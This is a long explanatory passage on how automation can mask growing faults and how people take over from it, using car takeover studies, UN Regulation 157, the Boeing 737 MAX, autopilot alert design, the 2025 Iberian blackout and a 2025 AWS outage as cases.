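Most of these figures describe a driver whom the car has just told to take over. Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a request. When the same experiment tested both conditions, drivers were about half a second slower without a request. Across all experiments, however, the raw average was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). This is probably because researchers tend to leave out the request when they study simpler automation, whose drivers are supposed to be watching the road anyway.

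Measuring a takeover time requires a definite starting point, so even the experiments without a takeover request began with an obvious event, such as a car braking ahead. A fault masked by the automation has no such event. This literature doesn't measure how long a driver would take to notice that the automation has been steering slightly against a soft tyre for ten minutes, and that delay could easily be the largest part of the total recovery time.

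#### The slowest drivers

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers, and a few take much longer than average. Melcher and colleagues (2015) gave drivers 10 seconds to take over at 100 km/h. The median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. Shorrock and Straeter similarly warn that an average time between equipment failures can be misleading because it doesn't show how much the times vary.

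The published averages probably understate how long drivers take to respond for other reasons too. Experimenters left out of the average some participants who never responded. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each participant went through several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. A masked failure on the road will usually be the driver's first. Zhang and colleagues write that collisions depend on the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe.

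Some evidence suggests that drivers respond faster outside the laboratory. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Favarò and colleagues (2019) gathered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' vehicles, and Liang and colleagues calculate from them an average response time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. But manufacturers usually test such cars with trained drivers whose job is to watch the road. Their response times are a fair measure of what an attentive professional can do, but are of little use for predicting how quickly a commuter using a phone would take over.

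### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads without further input from the driver. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the wider UN rules adopted in June 2026 take effect in January 2027.

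When a lane-keeping system can no longer continue, it must issue a transition demand that combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must intensify the demand, adding a vibration if there was none. Meanwhile the car keeps driving itself. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand before it begins to do so.

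At 130 km/h, the ten seconds look like this, if the car holds its speed until it starts to stop:

| Time since the demand | Distance covered | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 98 metres | Average driver in Zhang and colleagues' analysis takes over |
| 4 seconds | 144 metres | Latest moment for a more insistent demand |
| 6.7 seconds | 242 metres | Slowest driver in Melcher and colleagues' experiment takes over |
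| 8.7 seconds | 312 metres | Average takeover time plus average buffer, from Liang and colleagues |
| 10 seconds | 361 metres | Car may start to stop by itself |
| 19 seconds | 524 metres | Car is stationary, after braking at 4 metres per second squared |

By these figures, ten seconds is slightly more than an average driver needs. It is slightly too short for the slowest driver in the Melcher experiment, who would have 3.3 seconds left for a task that seems to take at least four.

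For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres beforehand. For an unforeseen event, the system has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than ten seconds before the event.

If the car's sensors detect a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in five and a half seconds unless it brakes. The average driver takes over after 2.7 seconds, with 102 metres left, and needs 82 metres to stop with full braking. A driver who takes 3.3 seconds will hit the lorry. The automation therefore cannot rely on the driver to brake in time. To stop gently, it has to begin braking about one second after detecting the lorry. If the car is still at full speed 130 metres away,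 braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can no longer prevent the collision. The regulation defines this as an imminent collision risk and requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

This puts Bainbridge's division of labour into law, with the automation responding to emergencies that last seconds and a person handling whatever can wait. The driver has ten seconds only because the automation must keep driving throughout. After a severe failure of the system or the car, the stop may begin immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system cannot then meet all its requirements. The regulation lists failing brakes as an example of a severe failure, so the driver with the overheated brakes is not guaranteed ten seconds.

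Several other provisions address the drivers who are slowest to take over. The car must continually check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. It may rely on evidence up to 30 seconds old, and then warn the driver for up to another 15 seconds before it has to issue a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could thus travel about 1.6 kilometres at 130 km/h before the ten seconds start. When the car issues a demand, its own screens must stop showing films and games. That rule does not cover a phone in the driver's hand, the distraction Zhang and colleagues found to matter most.

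The regulation also distinguishes holding the wheel from being ready to drive. If a driver responds to a demand to take over just by gripping the wheel, the system gives him control only after confirming that he is attentive, for instance because he is looking mainly at the road. He can still override the system by steering or braking. Looking at the road doesn't show that a driver understands the situation, but it is a better test of readiness than a hand on the wheel.

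### An assumed response: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers also make assumptions about how quickly a person will respond, and the approval of a design can depend on them. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, which tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it. The pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later.

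The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing judged the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that the pilot would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, and that the crew would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the safety requirements for the equipment are.

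Boeing had assumed that pilots would need almost no time to notice a failure, regain awareness of the situation and diagnose the problem. FAA guidance permitted this. Its flight-testing guide told manufacturers to assume that pilots would relieve such control forces at once, so that they would not last "for any significant duration".

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the control column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would set off MCAS in service. A false angle of attack also starts the stick shaker and corrupts the speed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers further alerts, so airline pilots would have several problems to recognise instead of the one the test pilots faced.

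Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019 with 157. Nobody survived either crash. In both, one sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened to a different crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect its electric motor, and the three crews reached that step in different ways or not at all:

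- On the earlier Lion Air flight, the crew trimmed against several nose-down movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain set the cutout switches, moved them back to normal, saw the problem return and set them again. The crew finished the flight trimming by hand.
- On Lion Air 610, the crew trimmed against more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few.
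- On Ethiopian 302, the crew discussed the cutout switches after the second movement and apparently set them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim worked again briefly, which suggests that someone had moved the switches back. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

Recovery failed at different stages in the two accidents. The Lion Air 610 crew had minutes to diagnose the problem and an effective way to hold the aircraft in the meantime, but never completed the diagnosis. The Ethiopian crew reached the right switches quickly, but using them did not end the emergency. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, which left the crew a weaker means of correcting an aircraft already far out of trim. If the crew had used the switches before the nose-down trim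 built up, they would have had much less to correct.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) adds that MCAS could not activate until the flaps were up, by which time the alarms had already begun and the pilots were busy diagnosing other problems. The paper argues that a person who could see the angle-of-attack sensor's output would probably have rejected it, since an aircraft that is accelerating and climbing normally is not stalling. But the pilots' instruments did not display the angle of attack.

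Boeing's assumptions were not reckless by the standards of the time. The company used them for all its models, they agreed with FAA guidance, and one of the three crews saved the aircraft. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and three flights are too few to show what proportion of crews would have coped. The NTSB's objection holds without that figure, because Boeing had tested the pilots' response without the alerts that would accompany the failure in service. The test could not support the assumption even if every pilot had passed it. The crew who recovered also had not acted in the immediate way Boeing described.

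The problem also predates the 737 MAX. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The Board made seven recommendations. Among other things, it asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, to require the same for other airliners, and to develop proper methods of testing assumptions about pilots. It also asked for cockpit systems that point the crew to the most urgent action when several alerts appear together, which would shorten diagnosis.

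Boeing's revised software reduces the need for a fast response. According to van Paassen and colleagues, MCAS now activates only if the two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each episode of high angle of attack. A single faulty sensor like those on these three flights would no longer activate it.

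## Showing how close the automation is to its limit

Operators have more time to recover if they see signs of trouble earlier. When automation masks a problem, the earliest sign is usually in the controller's effort, so researchers, regulators and pilots' groups have proposed showing operators that effort as well as its results.

### Measuring the reserve

For a single actuator, the capacity for manoeuvre, or reserve, has a simple formula:

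c = 1 − |u| / u_max

Here u is the current command, in either direction, and u_max is the largest command the actuator can carry out. The capacity is 1 when the actuator is idle and 0 when it is saturated. A 2,000-watt heater has a capacity of 0.5 at 1,000 watts and 0.05 at 1,900 watts.

On China Airlines 006, the autopilot could turn the control wheel by at most 22.9 degrees, which gives these values:

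| Time | Control wheel | Capacity for manoeuvre | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | centred | 1 | almost level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 0.69 | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | about 0.13 | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 0 | 3° left |

The reserve fell from full to nothing in just over two and a half minutes, while the bank hardly changed.

The result depends on whether the formula uses the autopilot's maximum or the pilot's. The wheel reached 59 degrees during the fall, and with that as the maximum, the capacity at 10:13:43 was still 0.61. A crew could use the autopilot's reserve to judge when it will run out and the pilot's reserve to judge whether taking over would help.

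The formula also measures how much of the command is unused, not how much effect the unused part would have. Suppose a car's automation uses 20% of the braking command to hold its speed downhill, and the brakes then lose half their strength. The automation now has to use 40%, so the displayed capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. But the remaining 60% of the command is only half as effective, so the true reserve is 0.3 of the full force of healthy brakes.

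The reserve alone also does not show how much time is left. The wheel on Flight 006 turned 13 degrees between 10:12:30 and 10:13:05. At that rate it would have turned the last 2.9 degrees in about 8 seconds, but it took 38. A trend like this is a good reason to act quickly, but a poor way to predict the time remaining.

### Sharing control according to the reserve

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two ways of using the reserve to divide work between a person and an autopilot. In one, the person takes over when the reserve changes abnormally. In the other, the autopilot keeps flying and the person adjusts how much reserve it keeps.

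#### Taking over

The takeover experiment ran on a laptop with an ordinary gaming joystick. At first, a simple autopilot kept a blue ball, representing the aircraft's nose, inside an orange circle that moved up and down. Then the simulated aircraft suddenly began to respond differently and with a delay, a tone sounded, and the participant took over the task.

The experimenters varied the timing of the tone. It came at the moment of the failure, 5.5 seconds later, or when a formula detected an unusual change in the reserve. The formula compared the reserve's rate of change with its average in normal flight, and triggered the tone when the smoothed difference reached three standard deviations. For the harsher of two failures, this took 1.1 seconds. Fifteen people tried that version, with these average results:

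| | Autopilot alone | Late tone | Immediate tone | Tone timed by the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 478 | 383 | 354 | 348 |
| Reserve score | 8.92 | 6.84 | 6.80 | 7.06 |
| Roughness of transfer | n/a | 216 | 82 | 26 |

(The reserve scores are higher than the published formula allows, so only the comparison between them means anything.)

People tracked the circle better than the failing autopilot did. Timing the tone by the reserve instead of sounding it at once made little difference to their accuracy. The gap is 6 points, with standard errors of about 15, and Eraslan and colleagues do not consider it significant.

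The roughness figures are less impressive than they look. They compare the tracking error in the ten seconds after the failure with the error in the ten seconds before. People who heard the late tone took control 6.6 seconds after the failure, so the autopilot was still flying for most of the second window. In the milder failure, which only three people tried, the late group took control after 11.1 seconds, so their score measures only the autopilot's tracking and not the transfer. The comparison between the immediate tone and the tone timed by the reserve is fairer, but the large difference in the table almost disappeared in the milder failure, where the scores were 209 and 203.

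The autopilot had the largest reserve because it was using the actuator poorly. So a large reserve is reassuring only if the system is also performing its task.

#### Supervising

The supervision experiment used a more capable, adaptive autopilot. It contains a model of how the aircraft ought to respond, compares the real response with it, and adjusts its own gains to reduce the difference. It also treats the top quarter of the actuator's range as a buffer. Commands below the buffer pass through unchanged, and larger ones are reduced:

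u = (w + μb) / (1 + μ)

Here w is the command the controller would otherwise send, b is the start of the buffer and μ is a number that the person chooses. In the experiment the actuator's maximum was 3 and the buffer started at 2.25. If the controller calls for the full 3, then:

| μ | Command sent | Capacity for manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 2.29 | 0.24 |

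Holding back the command keeps the aircraft from doing everything the autopilot was told to do. The autopilot would otherwise treat the shortfall as an error and adapt to it, so it also relaxes its target. Eraslan and colleagues call this graceful command degradation. The person has to choose a μ that keeps some reserve without giving up too much performance.

Ten of the earlier participants did this with a simulated F-16 fighter. Two failures in succession cut the actuators' effectiveness to 20% and then 15% of normal. A sound and a coloured line on the screen announced each failure and its severity. Graphs showed the reserve, the tracking of the target and how far the autopilot had relaxed that tracking. In training, the participants had learned the best μ for each severity, and had also learned that these values no longer worked when failures were combined.

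Software also gave the autopilot an estimate of how effective the actuators still were, which addresses the same problem as the weakened brakes. The estimate had a deliberate error of 0.2, at least as large as the quantity being estimated, but it still improved the results. When the experimenters reran the simulation without the estimate, using the participants' settings for μ, the reserve still averaged 1.16 times the desired level. With three autopilots that had no human help, the figure was between 0.81 and 0.92, and two of them did not respond to the second failure.

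This is good evidence for a buffer with a sensible setting, but weaker evidence that a person should choose the setting. The only comparison with a fixed μ set it to 50, far outside the participants' range of 1 to 20. Since the screen showed the severity and training had supplied suitable values, the software might have chosen μ just as well from a short table.

The participants were mostly university students, with one airline pilot who had 2,600 hours of experience. One pilot can't show how pilots in general would perform, and Eraslan and colleagues call the work a first step that needs more people and better simulators. The participants also heard a sound when they needed to act, a limitation that a larger sample would not fix. They didn't have to notice a shrinking reserve without an alert, as an operator would under masking.

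### Comparing the system with a model

A valve at 60 is alarming only to someone who knows that it normally sits at 40. If the normal value changes with the conditions, engineers can calculate it with a model of the healthy system. The gap between the measurement and the model's prediction is called a residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

When it is 10°C outside, holding the heated room at 20°C takes 1,000 watts. A window comes slightly open and lets out an extra 150 watts. If the heater stays at 1,000 watts, the room cools to 18.5°C. The model predicts 20°C, so the residual is −1.5 degrees and the fault is easy to see. A thermostat that fully corrects the error raises the heater's output to 1,150 watts, which returns the room to 20°C and eliminates the residual.

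The fault shows up again if the model accounts for the heater's power. A room with no fault should reach 21.5°C when heated with 1,150 watts, so a reading of 20°C gives a residual of −1.5 degrees. But an outdoor thermometer that reads 1.5 degrees too high would produce the same residual in a room with no fault. To avoid false alerts, an engineer might ignore residuals smaller than 2 degrees, and would then miss the window fault. Without feedback, the room's temperature would have fallen too far for a thermometer error to explain.

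Good control also makes the model harder to check. It keeps the system so steady that the data contain few examples of how the system responds to change. That is why the diagnostic procedure described earlier had to add a small test signal.

Some airliners already compare the automation's effort with other evidence, including the Boeing 737, whose monitor acted late in the Sriwijaya Air accident. The monitor switches off the automatic throttle when the autopilot needs a lot of spoiler to control roll and the calculated thrust of the two engines differs, according to the investigators' report, quoted by the aviation blog Satcom Guru (2022). Requiring both signs should prevent many false alarms, but one wrong reading can then delay the response, as the spoiler reading did on that flight.

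FlightGlobal reports that investigators found evidence of the fault in the aircraft's recorders, which showed abnormal throttle movement on seven flights in the year before the crash. On one of those flights, under the same captain, the aircraft banked to 41 degrees before the crew noticed and matched the throttles again. The maintenance log contained no pilot reports of the problem from any of the seven flights. Engineers could look for such patterns after each flight, when they have time to think and a false alert would lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than distracting a crew.

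### Alerts before the autopilot disengages

In 1991 an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet rolled into a steep bank so slowly that its crew did not notice, and it lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered. An autopilot failure can cause a roll like this. The incident is part of the background to *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, an FAA policy statement of February 2001. In it, the FAA asks manufacturers to alert pilots before a condition becomes so bad that taking over would require exceptional skill. Examples include an autopilot that has been close to its maximum roll authority for a specific period, low speed, and an aircraft significantly out of trim.

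Manufacturers and other commenters raised several objections. Some feared that an autopilot would have to stay engaged after a failure just to warn the crew, which would prolong the failure. The FAA clarified that failures requiring immediate disconnection need no earlier alert. The policy applies to conditions that last or build up, which an autopilot can mask.

Another commenter thought that alerts would make crews more dependent on automation and less likely to monitor the aircraft. The FAA replied that alerts add to a crew's vigilance without replacing it, and that pilots sometimes miss signs of trouble. The reply is a good argument for having an alert, but it does not settle whether crews would watch less closely once they had one, and neither side gave figures.

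The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance on approving autopilots, explains that a sustained roll command may mean the autopilot is compensating for uneven ice, fuel or thrust. It recommends considering an alert early enough for the crew to disengage the autopilot themselves, a principle it calls "bark before bite". Manufacturers may satisfy the underlying regulation in other ways.

The Boeing 737 MAX has an alert of this kind. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021), an amber message appears when the autopilot is using 75% of its roll authority, and a voice says "roll authority" twice at 100%. The message disappears only when use falls below 50%, so it doesn't flicker around the threshold. Flaps 2 Approach's *Roll Command Alerting System (RCAS)*, a flight-simulation enthusiast's guide, adds that the system is optional on late versions of the previous 737 generation.

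The same thresholds would have helped on China Airlines 006. The wheel had passed 75% of the autopilot's authority by 10:13:05, and the voice would have come at 10:13:43, which was 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. He might not have responded, but he could have heard it while he was looking at the airspeed.

Other alerts come later or cover other controls. Garmin's *Trim Alerts* describes a message that appears when the autopilot has already reached its limit and lacks the elevator authority to reach the desired flight condition. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, also wants better warnings about trim. Its *LOC-I and Aircraft Trim Systems* (2026) explains that crews usually have only indirect signs of the trim setting, and that in many accidents and incidents they never tried the trim switches, or did so only after a minute or two. It suggests simple monitoring,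 for example by sensors on the control surfaces.

IFALPA also notes that aircraft in these events usually reached their most extreme trim in less than a minute. An effort alert helps less in such cases. On Comair 3272, the autopilot held the wheel against the roll for only 14 seconds before disconnecting, so even an immediate alert would have given the crew no more warning than that.

### False alerts and unwatched displays

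An actuator can work hard for harmless reasons, such as a gust of wind. Suppose an alert sounds falsely once in 500 flying hours. The pilot in the earlier example, who meets a serious fault about once in 16 years, would hear a false alert about every ten months. Twenty of every 21 alerts would be false, and the pilot could easily learn to ignore them.

Designers can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold or by waiting until the effort has lasted for some time, but both shorten the warning. In the leaking tank, an alert at 70% valve opening would come at minute 30, and one at 95% would come at minute 55, five minutes before saturation. The leak is slow enough to allow a high threshold. On Flight 006, an alert delayed until ten seconds after the wheel passed 75% would still have come before the autopilot reached its limit, but on Comair 3272 the same delay would have used up most of the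 available warning time.

Crews can also miss a true alert among others. The 737 MAX crews faced several alerts from one faulty sensor, and the eighteen events that Rayo and colleagues re-analysed suggest that an effort alert may well arrive when a crew is already busy. In its 2001 policy, the FAA warns designers about related alerts that mask one another. EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires designers to prioritise warnings and minimise the effects of false ones in *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*. Since the MAX accidents, the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) has also required 737 pilots to practise with single malfunctions that set off several alerts. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves pilots to manage the overload.

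A permanent display avoids false alarms because it never interrupts anyone, but the operator has to look at it. The control wheel on Flight 006 showed how hard the autopilot was working, and nobody used that information. Bainbridge expected that operators would not watch a screen of target values if the automation hardly ever failed. She added that a computer that can calculate the right values should also be able to do the monitoring and raise the alarm.

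Watching a display of the limit also takes attention from other work. Trujillo and Gregory (2013), in *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, showed pilots how much of the safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using. With these displays, the pilots held altitude less accurately, rated the aircraft as slightly less controllable and reported more mental demand. Trujillo and Gregory measured these drawbacks, but only suggest that better awareness of the aircraft may outweigh them.

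Better designs may demand less of pilots' attention. *Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness* proposes adding the limits and the state of the automation to existing cockpit displays, where pilots already look. Pilots can also get cues by touch. In *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System*, three test pilots flew a modified Learjet in which a force in the control stick signalled that a protective system was active.

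A display of how hard the automation is working also reveals only some kinds of limit. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee designed a graphic for cars whose cruise control keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. It shows the gap in seconds, how fast the gap is changing and the time to a collision. They tested it in traffic that demanded more braking than the cruise control could apply and in rain that made the sensor fail. A gauge of braking reserve would warn the driver in the traffic case, but in the rain it might show a full reserve, because the system does not brake for a car it cannot detect.

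For a fault that builds up over a minute or more, a spoken alert about sustained effort by the automation therefore looks more useful than a gauge. The evidence comes more from recordings of accidents such as Flight 006 than from experiments.

### Failing obviously or gracefully

Bainbridge advised that automation should fail in an obvious way. This conflicts with graceful degradation, the engineering ideal of a system that loses performance gradually as conditions get worse. She objected that a gradual decline makes it harder to monitor for failure.

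Engineers have a good reason to keep automation engaged near its limit, since an abrupt stop can leave the operator with a bumpy transfer of control. Under the FAA's 2014 guidance, it is preferable for an autopilot to stay engaged while the aircraft is out of trim, provided that it alerts the crew. The crew then keeps the automation's help, and the problem is obvious to them.

The buffer that Eraslan and colleagues used can do something similar without an alarm. Suppose the room's thermostat holds back the top quarter of the heater's 2,000 watts until someone releases it. An ordinary thermostat could keep the room at 20°C until the temperature outside fell to 0°C, but this one can do so only down to 5°C. At 0°C outside, the room is at 15°C and 500 watts are still unused. The room cools gradually, and the people in it notice while the heater still has power to spare, so they can look for an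 open window or release the reserve. The drawback is that the room gets five degrees colder than it would with the heater at full power.

That drawback is minor in a living room but could be fatal in an aircraft that gives up height over mountains. Eraslan and colleagues leave the choice to the pilot, who can consider what the flight can safely lose.

Relaxing the target can also cause a new kind of masking. If the thermostat lowered its own setting to 15°C and displayed only the difference between that setting and the room temperature, it would show no error. The screen in the supervision experiment avoided this with a separate graph of how far the autopilot had relaxed its target. Any system that relaxes its target to save its reserve needs to keep displaying the original target.

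## Power grids, online services and AI agents

An autopilot is a single controller that one crew can take over from, but a national power grid has thousands of controllers acting on the same voltages, and nobody could take over from all of them. Large online services are similar, with programs that constantly repair, replace and restart one another. We can check whether masking and takeover still explain failures in such systems by asking, in each case, whether corrections hid a fault, which limit the system reached, who had to take over, and how long recovery took.

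### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, calls it Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessively high voltage in its briefing on the official investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

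Voltage depends on reactive power, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains for non-specialists. Coils and capacitors in an alternating-current grid take in energy and give it back twice in every cycle. Engineers say that coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and that capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A power line behaves like a coil when it carries a heavy current and more like a capacitor when it carries little, so voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded lines. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

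Spain was poorly equipped to control voltage in the south-west, where most of its wind and solar plants are. Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power smoothly and automatically, but only ten were providing this service that day, and few of them were in the south-west. Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, but had to switch them by hand. The wind and solar plants consumed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when their output fell, they consumed less and the voltage rose.

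Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, for about five minutes from 12:03 and for another three from 12:19. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, damped the swings by reconnecting ten lines, cutting exports to France and disconnecting some shunt reactors, all of which raise the voltage. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was within its limits.

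| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | The grid loses 727 megawatts of solar power near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | The grid loses another 928 megawatts across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
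| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Many of the plants disconnected because their protective equipment detected high voltage, although investigators could not establish the cause in every case. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, because the plant stopped consuming reactive power and the lines carried less current. Woods and Branlat describe this pattern, in which each part does its own job but harms the whole system. Some plants disconnected too early because their owners had set the protection to act below the voltage that the rules required the plants to withstand.

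#### A partial case of masking

Operators could see the voltage but not what was holding it there, which is the evidence for masking. According to pv magazine, the final report found that they could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. That gap mattered because some conventional plants were not doing what the operator asked. ENTSO-E found that these plants broke a rule requiring them to match the requested value at least 75% of the time, and Spain had no penalty for falling short.

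However, the control room operators must have known that the grid was having problems that morning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US research institute for the power industry, reports that voltages in many places had already risen into the emergency range and that operators had carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions. One shunt reactor in the south was switched on or off six times in three hours. Unlike an airline crew watching an autopilot, the operators were making many of the corrections themselves.

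Operators could still lose track of the grid's condition. The software that warns them what would happen if a line or a plant failed typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, and EPRI points out that a burst of switching can leave the grid in a high-risk state without operators knowing. According to EPRI, no public report describes what the Spanish tools were showing. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review while the industry was arguing over blame, and the review relied on an earlier factual report rather than the final one. These are reasons for caution about its criticism of the operators' choices, but its point about the software applies to any grid.

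So the blackout involved masking only in its last few minutes, and even then the correction had a visible side effect. The operators' actions stopped the swings but reduced the voltage margin, much as the autopilot on Air Algérie 5017 held altitude but let the speed fall.

#### Too slow rather than too weak

About 42% of Spain's reactor capacity, which could have lowered the voltage, was still disconnected at 12:32. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that operators had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the swings were pulling the voltage down. Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid only 22 seconds after the loss of the Granada transformer, which was too little time for anyone to decide which reactors to reconnect and do it by hand. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly.

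The last automatic defence was designed for a different emergency, a shortage of generation. When a shortage makes the grid's frequency fall, the equipment disconnects some customers to restore the balance. It worked as designed, but disconnecting customers also removed devices that consume reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

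A person would therefore have had to act before 12:32, while the voltage was still within limits. Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout* reports that by about 12:26 Red Eléctrica had used every available measure and ordered another conventional plant in the south to start, which would take an hour and a half. The grid collapsed seven minutes later. "Every available measure" is hard to reconcile with the idle reactors unless it means measures against the swings. EPRI also asked why nobody started hydroelectric plants, which start much faster, and found no answer in the public record.

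Engineers had to rebuild the grid piece by piece. They started some power stations without outside electricity and brought in power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to build up a local grid failed, and those regions had to wait for a connection from a neighbour. Telephone systems failed at local distribution companies and power stations, which slowed the coordination. Portugal's grid was complete again after 12 hours and Spain's after 16. A grid can be restarted after it collapses, while a crew can't restart an aircraft after a crash. But taking back control of the grid required hundreds of people in different companies to work together, which no single operator could have done alone.

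The investigators recommend automatic reactors and a live display of the reactive power still in reserve. The automatic reactors would probably have mattered more that day, because a display could have made the operators more cautious at 12:25 but could not have helped them at 12:33. EPRI thinks grid failures are shifting from a type that gave several early signs to a "break before leak" type, in which the failure comes before the warning signs.

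### A defect that nothing was correcting

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and much of the internet depends on it. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region, and other services failed too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition, a defect that appears only when two programs act in an unlucky order.

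The programs maintained the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address directory. One program regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, called Enactors, applied the plans independently so that one failure would not stop them all. Before starting, an Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several updates. By the time it reached the database's main address, a second Enactor had already installed a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor then began its routine clean-up and deleted that plan because it was so old. This removed every machine from the directory entry and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

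This part of the outage does not meet the test for masking. The defect had been in the software all along, but it had no growing effect for the automation to compensate for. The address was correct until 11:48 pm Pacific time, when it became empty, and customers noticed at once. A display of the automation's effort would have shown, at most, one Enactor retrying more than usual, and a slow Enactor was normally harmless. The limit was in the design, because nobody had foreseen that order of events.

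The automation could not continue, so engineers had to take over. They identified the directory as the cause in 50 minutes and restored it by 2:25 am, which included repairing their own internal tools that also needed the database.

The outage then continued for almost twelve hours after its original cause was gone. The program that manages the physical machines behind AWS's rented servers has to check in with each machine every few minutes, and these checks had been failing because the database was down. When the database returned, the program tried to re-register a very large number of machines at once. The queue was so long that registrations expired before they were complete, and the program queued them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It had no established procedure for recovering from it, and several attempts failed. At 4:14 am the engineers restricted incoming work and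 began restarting the program's hosts, which emptied the queues. Every machine was registered again by 5:28 am.

Automation caused the next problem as well. New servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, so the automatic health checks on them alternated between failing and passing. The checks repeatedly removed equipment from service and returned it, which overloaded the health-check system. They then triggered a larger automatic response that took working capacity out of service. The engineers regained control at 9:36 am by switching off that response, which was a safeguard, and the connection errors stopped.

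### Overloads that outlast their cause

Engineers call a failure metastable if a temporary disturbance starts it and the system's own behaviour keeps it going after the disturbance ends. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare, but surprisingly common among the widely reported outages of cloud services. Most involve retries, in which a program that gets no answer in time sends its request again. Retrying helps when a fault is brief but makes an overload worse.

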